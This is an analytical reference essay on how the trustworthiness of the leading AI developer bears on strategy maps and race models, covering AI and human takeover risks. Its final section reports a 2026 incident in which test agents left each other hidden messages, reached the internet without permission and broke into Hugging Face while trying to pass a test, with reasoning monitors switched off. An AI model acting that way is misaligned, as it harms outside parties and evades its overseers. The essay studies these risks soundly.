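# Intentions and trustworthiness of the leading AI actor as a strategic variable

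## What do AI strategy maps assume about whoever is ahead?

Many recommendations about AI strategy, or what governments, companies and researchers should do as AI systems approach and pass human ability, depend on how far ahead the leading developer is. But two developers with the same twelve-month lead could use it very differently. One might spend eight months testing whether its newest system would act against its operators, let in outside auditors, and answer to a board and a regulator that can stop a release. The other might spend all twelve months training a stronger system, keep auditors out, and have a chief executive whom nobody can overrule. Following advice to "extend the lead" would give the first developer more time for safety work, but it would give the second more time alone with a technology that no one else can check.

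The leading actor, or leader, is the company, state or group that controls the most capable AI systems at a given time. Its lead is its distance from the next actor, usually measured in months of progress. The value of a year's lead depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A leader twelve months ahead has somewhat better tools than its rivals if takeoff lasts a decade, but if it lasts six months, the leader may have vastly more capable systems before anyone else reaches human level. The value of a lead also depends on the offence–defence balance, or whether advanced AI makes attacking or defending easier. With a fast takeoff and easy attack, a lead can grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

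Some strategists have wanted a leader to use that kind of power for a pivotal act, which is one large action by one actor meant to end the danger from unsafe AI, such as shutting down all rival projects. Others think such an act is too dangerous to attempt and prefer a pivotal process, in which many actors change what they do, over many steps, to reach the same goal.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who favour racing what a country should do once it has reached human-level AI a year, or at most two, before China. If the winner stands by while China catches up, it has gained very little. Otherwise it has to use its advantage, and the value of the lead then depends on what the winner wants to do and who can stop it.

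An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its controller wants, whatever that is. AI systems that lack this property could seize lasting control against their developers' wishes, which is called AI takeover. Intent alignment still leaves the danger of human takeover, in which a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting, unchecked power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a list of ways the next few years could go wrong, has separate entries for catastrophic misalignment and the concentration of power among a few humans. Either kind of takeover could end in lock-in, a state of affairs that is nearly impossible to reverse.

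### Three strategies and two axes

A strategy map matches conditions to recommended strategies. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) give one of the most explicit in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, where they compare three broad plans for what they call transformative AI.

Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules secure an advantage for "trustworthy developers", who use it to build aligned systems and deploy them widely to defend against dangerous ones. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a coalition of its allies nationalises or nearly nationalises its AI companies and races to a dominant position. It is meant to become an "accountable" hyperpower that keeps everyone else's dangerous AI in check. A Global Moratorium would slow or stop frontier development above some level of capability, mostly through international control of chips and large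 training runs, to allow more time for research and institutions.

The choice between them depends on two axes, timeline and alignment difficulty. The timeline is the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Short means under five years, medium five to twenty, and long more than twenty. Alignment difficulty is rated from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3 current training methods suffice, at 4 to 7 experimental methods such as probes of a model's internal workings are sufficient, and at 8 to 10 the problem needs fundamentally new approaches or has no solution.

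Martin and colleagues favour Cooperative Development when timelines are long, however hard alignment is, and rule it out when timelines are very short because the incentives to race or defect become too strong. Strategic Advantage does best when timelines are fairly short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. They prefer the moratorium when alignment is very hard, unless timelines are long, and see a stronger case for it when timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is easier.

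They then add takeoff speed and the offence–defence balance, which they argue partly follow from the axes already on the map. A longer timeline generally implies a slower takeoff. Harder alignment shifts the balance towards offence because reliable defensive AI becomes harder to build and stray AI systems become more threatening. Shorter timelines also favour offence, because a whole society has to adopt a defence through legal and consensual means, whereas one attacker only needs the technology to work. Fast takeoff and a temporary offensive edge for early movers both favour Strategic Advantage, while a lasting shift towards offence favours the moratorium.

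The leader's character is not one of the four variables, but the descriptions of the leading actors make assumptions about it. Under Cooperative Development, the developers who receive an advantage are described as trustworthy. The plan works by widening the gap between "responsible and irresponsible developers", which presupposes that the responsible ones are ahead and that somebody can identify them. The hyperpower is accountable by design. A warning that a botched moratorium might slow the leading project describes that project as "safer and based in the West".

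The paper discusses the leader's character in several places. It warns that Strategic Advantage concentrates power in one actor who could become corrupt, and calls this a single point of failure. For that strategy, it mentions civilian oversight, red lines and constitutional limits. Its list of further considerations includes the chance that a centralised project goes bad and how far to trust AI companies' safety culture. It reports the objection that Cooperative Development depends on companies caring about safety, and the reply that regulation, public pressure and market incentives can do much to keep development safe without complete trust. It describes a moratorium as more appealing if no country's military and security decision-makers are trustworthy enough to attempt a national project. Its criteria for a good outcome rule out a stable authoritarian surveillance state, even one whose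 citizens have lives worth living.

None of this changes the heat map's boundaries, though, because the authors assume a reader who is roughly indifferent between the three strategies before considering timelines and difficulty. They call this assumption unrealistic. They say that someone who dislikes Strategic Advantage for other reasons, such as a fear that it would cause a global conflict, should still dislike it less as alignment gets easier and timelines get shorter.

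For a fear of war that advice seems right, or near enough. Distrust of the leader behaves differently, because the harm a badly motivated leader can do with AI depends on the AI obeying it. A small calculation shows the effect. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's AI does what the leader wants, and *q* the chance that the leader wants something good. Write *G* for the value of the outcome if both hold, *B* for the value if the AI obeys a bad leader, and *C* for the value if the AI escapes control. The expected value of handing dominance to this leader is then

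*p* × [*q* × *G* + (1 − *q*) × *B*] + (1 − *p*) × *C*

This example uses the illustrative values *G* = 100, *B* = 10 and *C* = 0. If alignment is easy (*p* = 0.9), lowering confidence in the leader (*q*) from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the value from about 82 to about 50. If alignment is hard (*p* = 0.2), the same change reduces it from about 18 to 11. The reduction is more than four times as large when alignment is easy.

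The map leaves out the leader's intentions, which matter most when alignment is easy. Easy alignment is also one of the conditions under which Martin and colleagues recommend a dominant project, the strategy they call Strategic Advantage. When alignment is hard, they recommend a moratorium, and they say that progress becomes a "suicide race" in which it makes no difference who builds the technology. A reader who distrusts the likely winner therefore can't correct the map by applying the same penalty throughout.

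### "Better for you to win than for the other guy"

A reader raised a similar worry in the comments under the post. The reader argued that Strategic Advantage makes sense only for someone confident that alignment is easy, that their side will win the race, and that their side's victory would be better than the rival's. The reader added that it relies on a thin notion of alignment, in which the AI does what its creator intends and need not behave ethically. The reader then asked how likely a US-controlled AI, or more accurately one controlled by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei or Mark Zuckerberg, is to bring about a global utopia, and how likely a Chinese one is. The reader thought people were too quick to assume that the first probability is larger.

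Martin replied that all three plans have enormous downsides and that his case rests mainly on whether centralised development "under any actor" is better than the spread of transformative AI to many potentially malicious ones, rather than on a comparison of countries. He thinks US control would be better than control by the Chinese Communist Party, and notes that Strategic Advantage assumes extensive government oversight of the companies. But he says this "doesn't remotely justify" the strategy, which also requires alignment to be easy or moderately difficult and good evidence that an arms race is coming regardless.

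If attack is much easier than defence, a world with a thousand owners of dangerous AI is only as safe as the worst of them. A single mediocre owner could then be safer than many, since even a selfish ruler has reasons to prevent an engineered pandemic.

But the comparison holds for "any actor" only if proliferation is almost certain to end in disaster. If proliferation is merely very dangerous, the answer depends on how bad the monopolist is and whether anyone could later remove it, which is what the reader had asked. The reader's list of three chief executives also points to a distinction that the US–China framing hides. "US control" could mean control by an elected government under judicial review or by one man and his board.

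Elsewhere, Martin considers it clearly better for democratic societies to control a dominant AI than for countries like China to do so, if those are the options, and he expects democracies to develop it under safer conditions. He also thinks an arms race would be extraordinarily dangerous, and did not favour racing on the evidence he had. He complains that people who fear the race tend to play down authoritarianism, while people who fear authoritarianism tend to assume that alignment will be manageable. In his view, how hostile an adversary is has no logical connection with how dangerous it is to rush AI development. Similarly, a government's form and its caution with AI are separate facts, so an argument for democratic leadership needs evidence on both.

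Martin also conceded in the comments that each of the map's recommendations is conditional on the reader being certain about timelines and difficulty. He agreed that with full probability distributions, the moratorium would probably do better than the map suggests. The same reasoning supports using a distribution over leaders, though nobody in the exchange proposed one.

### Greenblatt's plans and the will to use a lead

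In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, orders his plans by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment and how much lead time it provides. He also includes a Plan E, for the case in which almost nobody tries. Each plan requires something different of whoever is in charge. His Plan A is separate from the Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

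| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work | What it needs from those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | They keep an agreement for a decade and hold takeoff to a slow pace |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | It secures a lead and spends it on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | It uses its lead for misalignment work, then hands work over to AI quickly and perhaps untidily |
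| D | A small team inside a company | Little, with limited computing power | Management tolerates the team and leaves it some resources |
| E | Almost nobody | Next to none | Nothing yet; the task is to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He favours putting most effort into making Plans C and D go better, which gives a large role to the staff and leaders of AI companies.

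Greenblatt's map gives far more weight than the other to one dimension of the leader's character. Political will to reduce misalignment risk is very close to what distinguishes a careful leader from a careless one. Greenblatt doesn't assume the leader has it, and the companies in Plans D and E mostly don't. His risk estimates vary more than tenfold across the plans, which suggests that he thinks it matters a great deal. It is harder to say how much of that spread comes from will and how much from a longer lead, because the two rise together. No plan clearly covers a government that is three years ahead but spends none of that time on safety.

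The measure of success also assumes a benign leader, because the percentages count only AI takeover. A government could carry out Plan B perfectly, spending the three years it gained on safety research and ending with systems that obeyed it completely. If its head of state then used those systems to cancel elections for good, the takeover figure would not change. Greenblatt's title limits the plans to misalignment risk, which is a reasonable scope for his purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the ranking as a ranking of overall outcomes. Plan B assumes that it is safe for a government to have a long lead and obedient AI, and Plan C assumes the same about a company.

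Another Redwood Research piece, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, usefully makes the assumption about the leading developer explicit by separating two reasons a developer might accept risk. In the first case, the developer perfectly shares the adviser's preferences and beliefs, but has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous for the competitor to catch up. In the second, the developer cares much less about the risks, and people who do care have only some influence over it. The developer could have the same twelve-month lead in both cases, but the adviser would have to bargain for a safety budget in the second instead of just helping the developer decide how to use it.

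Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives its imaginary developer, Magma, the sole objective of minimising risks on the scale of AI or human takeover. A plan for Magma can recommend dangerous actions with some confidence because its author has fixed Magma's motives in advance, which nobody can do for a real company.

### Aims, care and constraint

"Benign" combines at least three properties. A leader's aims are what it would do with powerful AI that works as it intends. Its care is how much of its lead it uses to lower the risk of an AI disaster; the developer that used eight months of its twelve-month lead for testing shows a lot of care. Constraint is how far law, partners, staff and rivals can hold the leader to its promises and stop it from abusing its power. For a strategist, trustworthiness is how far others can rely on all three to remain good, including after the leader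 has gained power.

Three kinds of leader are troubling for different reasons. A reckless company lacks care. Its founders may sincerely want to cure diseases and make everybody rich, and courts may well be able to hold them to account, but they use their lead to build the next product and hope that the system is safe. An authoritarian state mainly lacks constraint, since no court, newspaper or opposition party can make it keep a promise. Its aims may also be bad, depending on the state. It may still take care, because a ruling party that fears losing control of its own territory has good reason to fear losing control of its machines. An ideological faction, whether it holds a company or a ministry, has bad aims. It wants to impose something on everyone else, and it may be disciplined and patient in doing so.

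These failures interact. Care makes the AI more likely to obey. This only helps if the leader has good aims, but if its aims are terrible, care lowers the chance of AI takeover and raises the chance that a human takeover succeeds. Most people would probably still prefer a careful tyrant to a careless one, because humanity survives the careful one. But greater safety doesn't always lead to a better outcome, and someone who helps a leader with its safety work is also, a little, helping it get what it wants. Constraint is the only one of the three that can make up for a lack of the others. A regulator can force a reckless company to test, and a working legislature can stop a faction from using what it has built.

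On this reading, the two maps have different gaps. Martin and colleagues fold all three properties into words like "trustworthy" and "accountable", then sort strategies by timelines and difficulty. Greenblatt varies the leader's level of care across his plans but leaves the leader's aims out of his measure of risk. Neither map lets a reader work out how the recommendation would change if the leader were careful and clever but answerable to nobody.

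"The leader" rarely has one mind, though the discussion so far has treated it as if it did. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a company that pays lip service to catastrophic risk while about ten of its staff seriously worry about it. Those ten can gather evidence of danger, do alignment research and put some safety measures in place, provided that the measures are cheap, use little computing power and don't annoy their colleagues enough to get reversed. Someone judging whether the company is careful would reach different answers by looking at its official policy, its budget and its ten worried employees. Investors may also push for an early release, and a government may want the system for its army.

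The decision-maker can also change partway through a plan. Strategic Advantage begins with private companies and ends with a state in control of what they built. Some versions of Cooperative Development also involve a handover. Martin and colleagues cite a checklist from the AI company Anthropic under which the developer verifies that its systems are aligned, then passes them to the government or some more accountable decision-maker. Any trust the developer had earned by then would give an outsider very little information about the people receiving the systems.

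## When does a longer lead make the outcome better?

The usual argument for a longer lead is that it gives the leader more time to work on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this argument, and several later models of AI races build on it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents everything that makes it good at the job and is set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety.

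The model measures capability and safety in the same unit. A lead of 1 equals all the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of that. The length of a lead in months depends on how much safety work slows a project down, which the model does not specify.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

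The link between lead and safety appears when every team knows every other team's capability. Call the gap between the two most capable teams Δ, and suppose the top team chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the top team win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking therefore pays when

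*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which rearranges to *s* > Δ / *e*.

The top team chooses the highest safety level *s* it can have without losing the race, which is Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ / *e* is larger than 1. The second team stays right behind with a safety level of *s* − Δ, so it would win if the top team became any more careful.

When enmity (*e*) is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives the top team a safety of 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.4. Halving enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead would.

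Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk of disaster over all the leads that chance might produce. With two teams, enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance rises to 83%, mostly because the runner-up tends to be closer when more teams compete. Halving enmity in the two-team race lowers the chance from 67% to 42%. These figures should not be read as forecasts, but the directions of the changes make sense.

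The leader in this model is unusually well behaved. It knows exactly how risky its AI is, and it uses its whole lead to make the AI safer whenever it needs to, because it would lose everything it wanted in a disaster.

### What the outcome is worth to everyone else

The model gives payoffs to the racing teams but not to people outside the race. A team that wants to cure malaria and a team that wants to rule the world both score 1 when their AI works. Enmity measures only how much the other teams would mind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate an expected payoff, also averaged over the competitors. For a given number of teams and level of enmity, that payoff rises in proportion to safety, so anything that makes the winner's AI more likely to work counts as an improvement, whoever wins.

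Adding a value for everyone else changes this. The following formula is this reference's own illustration, and none of the papers discussed here contains it:

*W* = (*k*Δ / *e*) × (*v* − *h*Δ)

The first bracket is the chance that the leader's AI works, capped at 1. The variable *k* stands for the leader's care, measured as the fraction of the safety its lead allows that it actually takes. The 2013 model in effect sets *k* at 1, but the record of real companies may not support that assumption.

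The second bracket is the value to everyone else of a working AI in this leader's hands. The variable *v* represents the leader's aims, where 1 is as good as anyone could hope for, 0 is as bad as a disaster, and negative values are worse. The variable *h* represents the leader's lack of constraint. If *h* is zero, others can hold the leader to its promises however far ahead it gets. If *h* is above zero, a longer lead makes the outcome worse for others, because the leader has more power to abuse and fewer people can stop it.

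The first case is a fully constrained leader that is as careful as its lead allows (*h* = 0, *k* = 1), in a race with *e* = 1. If its aims are mediocre (*v* = 0.4) and its lead is 0.5, *W* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If its aims are much better (*v* = 0.8) but its lead is only 0.2, *W* is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The leader with mediocre aims does better because its AI is far more likely to work, which is a serious point for people who worry mainly about a leader's character. But the leader with better aims comes out ahead if its lead exceeds 0.25, or if the other leader is less than 80% as careful as its lead allows.

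The leader's aims also matter more as the lead grows. Raising *v* from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.08 at a lead of 0.2 and 0.20 at a lead of 0.5. So strategists who favor a very long lead have the most reason to ask who would hold it.

If *v* is below zero, every extra month of lead does harm. At *v* = −0.2, *W* is −0.04 for a lead of 0.2 and −0.10 for a lead of 0.5, and extra care does harm too. But a negative *v* is a strong claim, because it means that a working AI in this leader's hands would be worse for everyone else than the disaster, which could be human extinction. The question of whether anyone's aims are that bad arises mainly for ideological factions. A leader who is merely greedy or vain probably has a low *v* that is still above zero, in which case a longer lead improves the outcome under the formula as long as *h* is zero.

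This advice can fail for ordinary leaders when nothing constrains them. The table assumes a leader that has the best possible aims and uses its whole lead for safety, but that nobody can hold to account (*k* = *v* = *h* = 1, again with *e* = 1).

| Lead (Δ) | Chance that the AI works | Worth to others if it works | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

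Up to a lead of 0.5, the gain in safety outweighs the growing danger of abuse. Beyond that, a longer lead makes everyone else worse off, and at 0.8 they are no better off than at 0.2. In general, *W* is highest at a lead of *v* / 2*h*, unless the AI is certain to work at some shorter lead, in which case that lead is best. For the mediocre leader with *v* = 0.4 and *h* = 1, the best lead is 0.2. A lead of 0.5 is now worth −0.05, down from 0.20 when others could hold this leader to account.

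Lower enmity has an advantage over a longer lead here because it improves safety without giving the leader more power over everyone else. At *e* = 1, the unconstrained leader in the table needs a lead of 0.4 to reach a safety of 0.4, and *W* is 0.24. At *e* = 0.5, it reaches the same safety with a lead of 0.2, and *W* is 0.32. Enmity probably also depends on the leader. Rivals who expect to live decently if it wins have less reason to gamble on overtaking it, so a leader they trust can take more precautions. This only helps if rivals hear that the leader is trustworthy and believe it.

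The formula leaves out who would win otherwise. A leader with *v* = −0.1 and a lead of 0.2 gives a *W* of −0.02, but stopping it would lower *W* to −0.10 if a rival with *v* = −0.5 took its place with the same lead. The formula also assumes that the leader knows the risk. A leader that thinks its AI has a 90% chance of working when the true figure is 50% will stop testing too soon, and its staff may sincerely believe that they have been careful. The formula also keeps *v*, *k* and *h* fixed, although people can change when they gain power. The assumption that *h*Δ grows linearly with the lead is a guess too. A real leader might be harmless below some threshold and unstoppable above it, in which case the best lead would be just below the threshold and very hard to find.

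### Luck, secrecy and desperate rivals

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which a higher score only makes winning more likely. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much more likely. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 99% of the time when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the Δ / *e* that Armstrong and colleagues found.

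More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In a decisive race, the slightest edge determines the winner, so both states have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Cutting corners barely improves a state's chances when success depends mostly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness if states don't know their rivals' capabilities, except where the risk is zero. If states do know them, they prove only that risk is higher at the most decisive extreme than at the least decisive one. A lead therefore reduces risk most in the races that are most dangerous to begin with.

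Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The war had also grown much worse by then, so the example can't show that greater certainty changed the government's behaviour. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose. By the logic of Δ / *e*, the US should have become more careful as its rival weakened.

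A lead can also go unnoticed. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information about rivals has two opposite effects. When states discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the weaker one sees little point in taking risks and the stronger one can relax, but states that discover they are close drop their precautions to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In one of their simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6 and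 more dangerous above that.

The missile race of the 1950s fits this argument well. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The US hadn't known it was ahead, so its lead could not make it any calmer. In space, Sputnik made it public that the US was slightly behind, and the US hurried to catch up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues pick one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and knowledge (public or private), so the cases illustrate their model but don't test it.

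This suggests that an AI leader with a long lead would benefit from letting rivals see how far ahead it is. A leader that is barely ahead would do better to keep quiet about its lead, at least in a decisive race. Outsiders who want to judge the leader would then learn the least about it when the race is closest.

A longer lead also helps less if the losers can cause a disaster too. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety, and the race becomes more dangerous as that share grows. Losers are likely to be weaker states that take fewer precautions. The leader also has less reason to be careful, because it bears the whole slowdown from its own precautions while its rival can still cause a disaster.

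In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe go further and find cases where a close race is safer than a spread-out one. In their model, states can use a technology before they know how to limit its risks or wait until they understand it better. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on the technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A leader with a very hostile and capable rival may therefore be in most danger with a moderate lead, when the rival can still win but only by taking risks. A policy that turns such a leader's tiny lead into a moderate one could raise the risk of disaster, even before considering the leader's aims.

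### When the racers differ

Most of these results assume that the racers differ only in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they would find a disaster. They expect democracies to mind more than autocracies, partly because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. Their model assumes that this difference holds in technology races and doesn't test it. Under that assumption, races become safer as the racers come to see disaster as worse, and a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy. In terms of *W*, the leader's *k* depends on its rival's character as well as its own, so a careful developer can look careless for a while because of whom it is racing.

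*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that actors prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and the least cautious of them would then decide the outcome for everyone. This can't happen in the 2013 model, because the most capable team stays in front by cutting its own precautions, but it can happen once luck plays a part. The 2026 paper cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That number probably overstates the danger, because few of those programmes could have paid for the computing power that frontier systems need.

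*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models only two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, partly because of that concentration of computing power and talent. Each state chooses whether to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win. The states care about winning and about the harm from a catastrophe, which the model expresses as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

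Both states race when they are level and think a catastrophe would do fairly little harm. A gap between them makes possible a pattern called Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. If the winner takes everything, uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1 on the paper's scale), and the gap is 0.2, the paper's formulas imply that the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. The frontrunner pauses, even if the laggard races, once the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.35 times the value of victory. The laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between those two thresholds, the frontrunner's pause reduces its chance of winning to 62%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

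The lead makes this pause worthwhile for the leader. At parity, a state facing a racing rival would pause only if a catastrophe were nearly nine times as bad as victory is good. So the model supports the usual case for a longer lead, with two conditions. First, the leader has to believe that a catastrophe would be very bad, because otherwise it races and its lead makes the outcome no safer. Second, whether the pause is good for everyone else depends on the laggard's aims, because the pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If those aims are much worse than the leader's, the lower risk of catastrophe may not make up for that increase. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and leave differing beliefs to later work.

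*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each decide when to deploy an AI that might ruin them both, and it lets their beliefs about safety differ. Its results suggest that worrying about catastrophe may not make a leader more patient. If the players think their systems are equally safe, each faces the same risk of ruin whoever deploys first. The risk then cancels out when a player compares deploying first with deploying second, so even an enormous potential catastrophe deters neither of them. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the risk of catastrophe gives it a reason to deploy sooner. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, which equals the loss from ruin times the difference in safety that the player perceives.

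Suppose that deployment costs 10 and that a player thinks both systems have a 50% chance of being safe. In a winner-takes-all race, it deploys if the prize is worth at least 20. Now suppose it comes to believe that its rival's system has only a 40% chance of being safe. If it values the loss from a disaster at 50, it deploys for a prize of at least 10. If it values the loss at 100, it deploys whatever the prize. The more a player fears disaster from a less safe rival, the smaller the prize it needs to deploy, and both players can believe at the same time that their own system is the safer one. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

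The saviour's argument is weak because it assumes that if a player doesn't deploy now, its rival will. A leader with a real lead can also wait and test, so the argument should become weaker as the lead grows. This is a good reason to want a leader who is sincerely worried about everyone else's carelessness to have a long lead. But it doesn't show that the leader is right to think itself safer, and a leader who overestimates its rivals will think its lead is shorter than it is.

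Tan also compares the race with what a benevolent planner would choose, a benchmark that the 2013 model lacks. The planner waits longer than either player would, but considers only the players' welfare, not that of people outside the race. Across these models, the racers differ in capability, in how much they fear disaster and in how safe they think they are. None of the models distinguishes a winner who would share the benefits with the world from one who would oppress everyone else.

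*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a race game of at least five rounds, and unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback. How the game had gone so far and whether a player was behind explained unsafe choices better than the maximum risk or the player's measured taste for risk. Because the risk fell only on the player who took it, the experiment can't show how people behave when their gamble endangers everyone, and playing a game is very different from running an AI company. Still, it suggests that *k* depends partly on the size of the lead, not just on the leader's traits. An outsider who sees a leader behave carefully while far ahead may learn little about how it would behave with a rival three weeks behind.

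## What changes if the leader is a reckless company?

A reckless company may have good aims, but it takes little care, so it uses little of its lead to make its AI safer. Its leaders may not believe in the risk, in which case they will stop testing too early and think they have acted responsibly. They may believe in the risk but face commercial pressure, because customers and investors reward an early release more than a safer, later one. Or they may be willing to delay a release but have so little control of their organisation that they never hear about the problems that would justify waiting.

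A longer lead mainly relieves commercial pressure, because a company loses less by waiting when no rival is close behind. It does little if the company's leaders doubt the risks, since being further ahead doesn't give them a reason to change their minds. If the company supervises its systems poorly, a longer lead may increase the danger, because the company can use the extra time to build stronger systems that it supervises just as badly.

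### What else a lead can buy

When the leading company spends little of its lead on safety, getting it to spend a larger share does far more for safety than lengthening the lead. Suppose a company is twelve months ahead and spends two of those months on safety. If its lead grows to eighteen months and the share stays the same, it spends three months on safety, a gain of one. If a regulator or its own staff instead get it to spend half of its existing lead on safety, it spends six months, a gain of four.

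The company can spend the other ten months on products, which bring in money for chips and staff, or on winning customers who will find it hard to leave later. It can also spend them on further capability. This option is the most tempting for people who take the risk seriously, because it seems to keep time in reserve for safety. The company extends its lead now and plans to use it for safety research once its systems are dangerous enough for that research to be informative.

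This plan has some merit, since a month of testing on a nearly dangerous system probably teaches more than a month on a weak one. But the company has to stop and use the time it saved later, when its product is more valuable and stopping costs more. It also runs new systems internally long before it sells them, so one can become dangerous before the company stops. In the accidents of 2026, the AI systems did their damage during tests.

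### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when agents in a training run began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. By late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using these messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. The security team rebuilt it and OpenAI resumed testing, though the people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were.

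The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July while looking for ways to pass a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a breach. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

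OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented this. It used automatic monitors to read the agents' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI had a reason to leave safeguards off, because a test of what a model can do has to let it try. Still, the version that could do the most harm had much weaker protection than the version customers used.

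OpenAI then gave up some time by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The company also moved staff to security and alignment, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. Besides the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI noted that the pause did not stop all research.

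OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the break-in. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described a company trying to regain the initiative with a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best. OpenAI first released the model only to businesses, to give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems.

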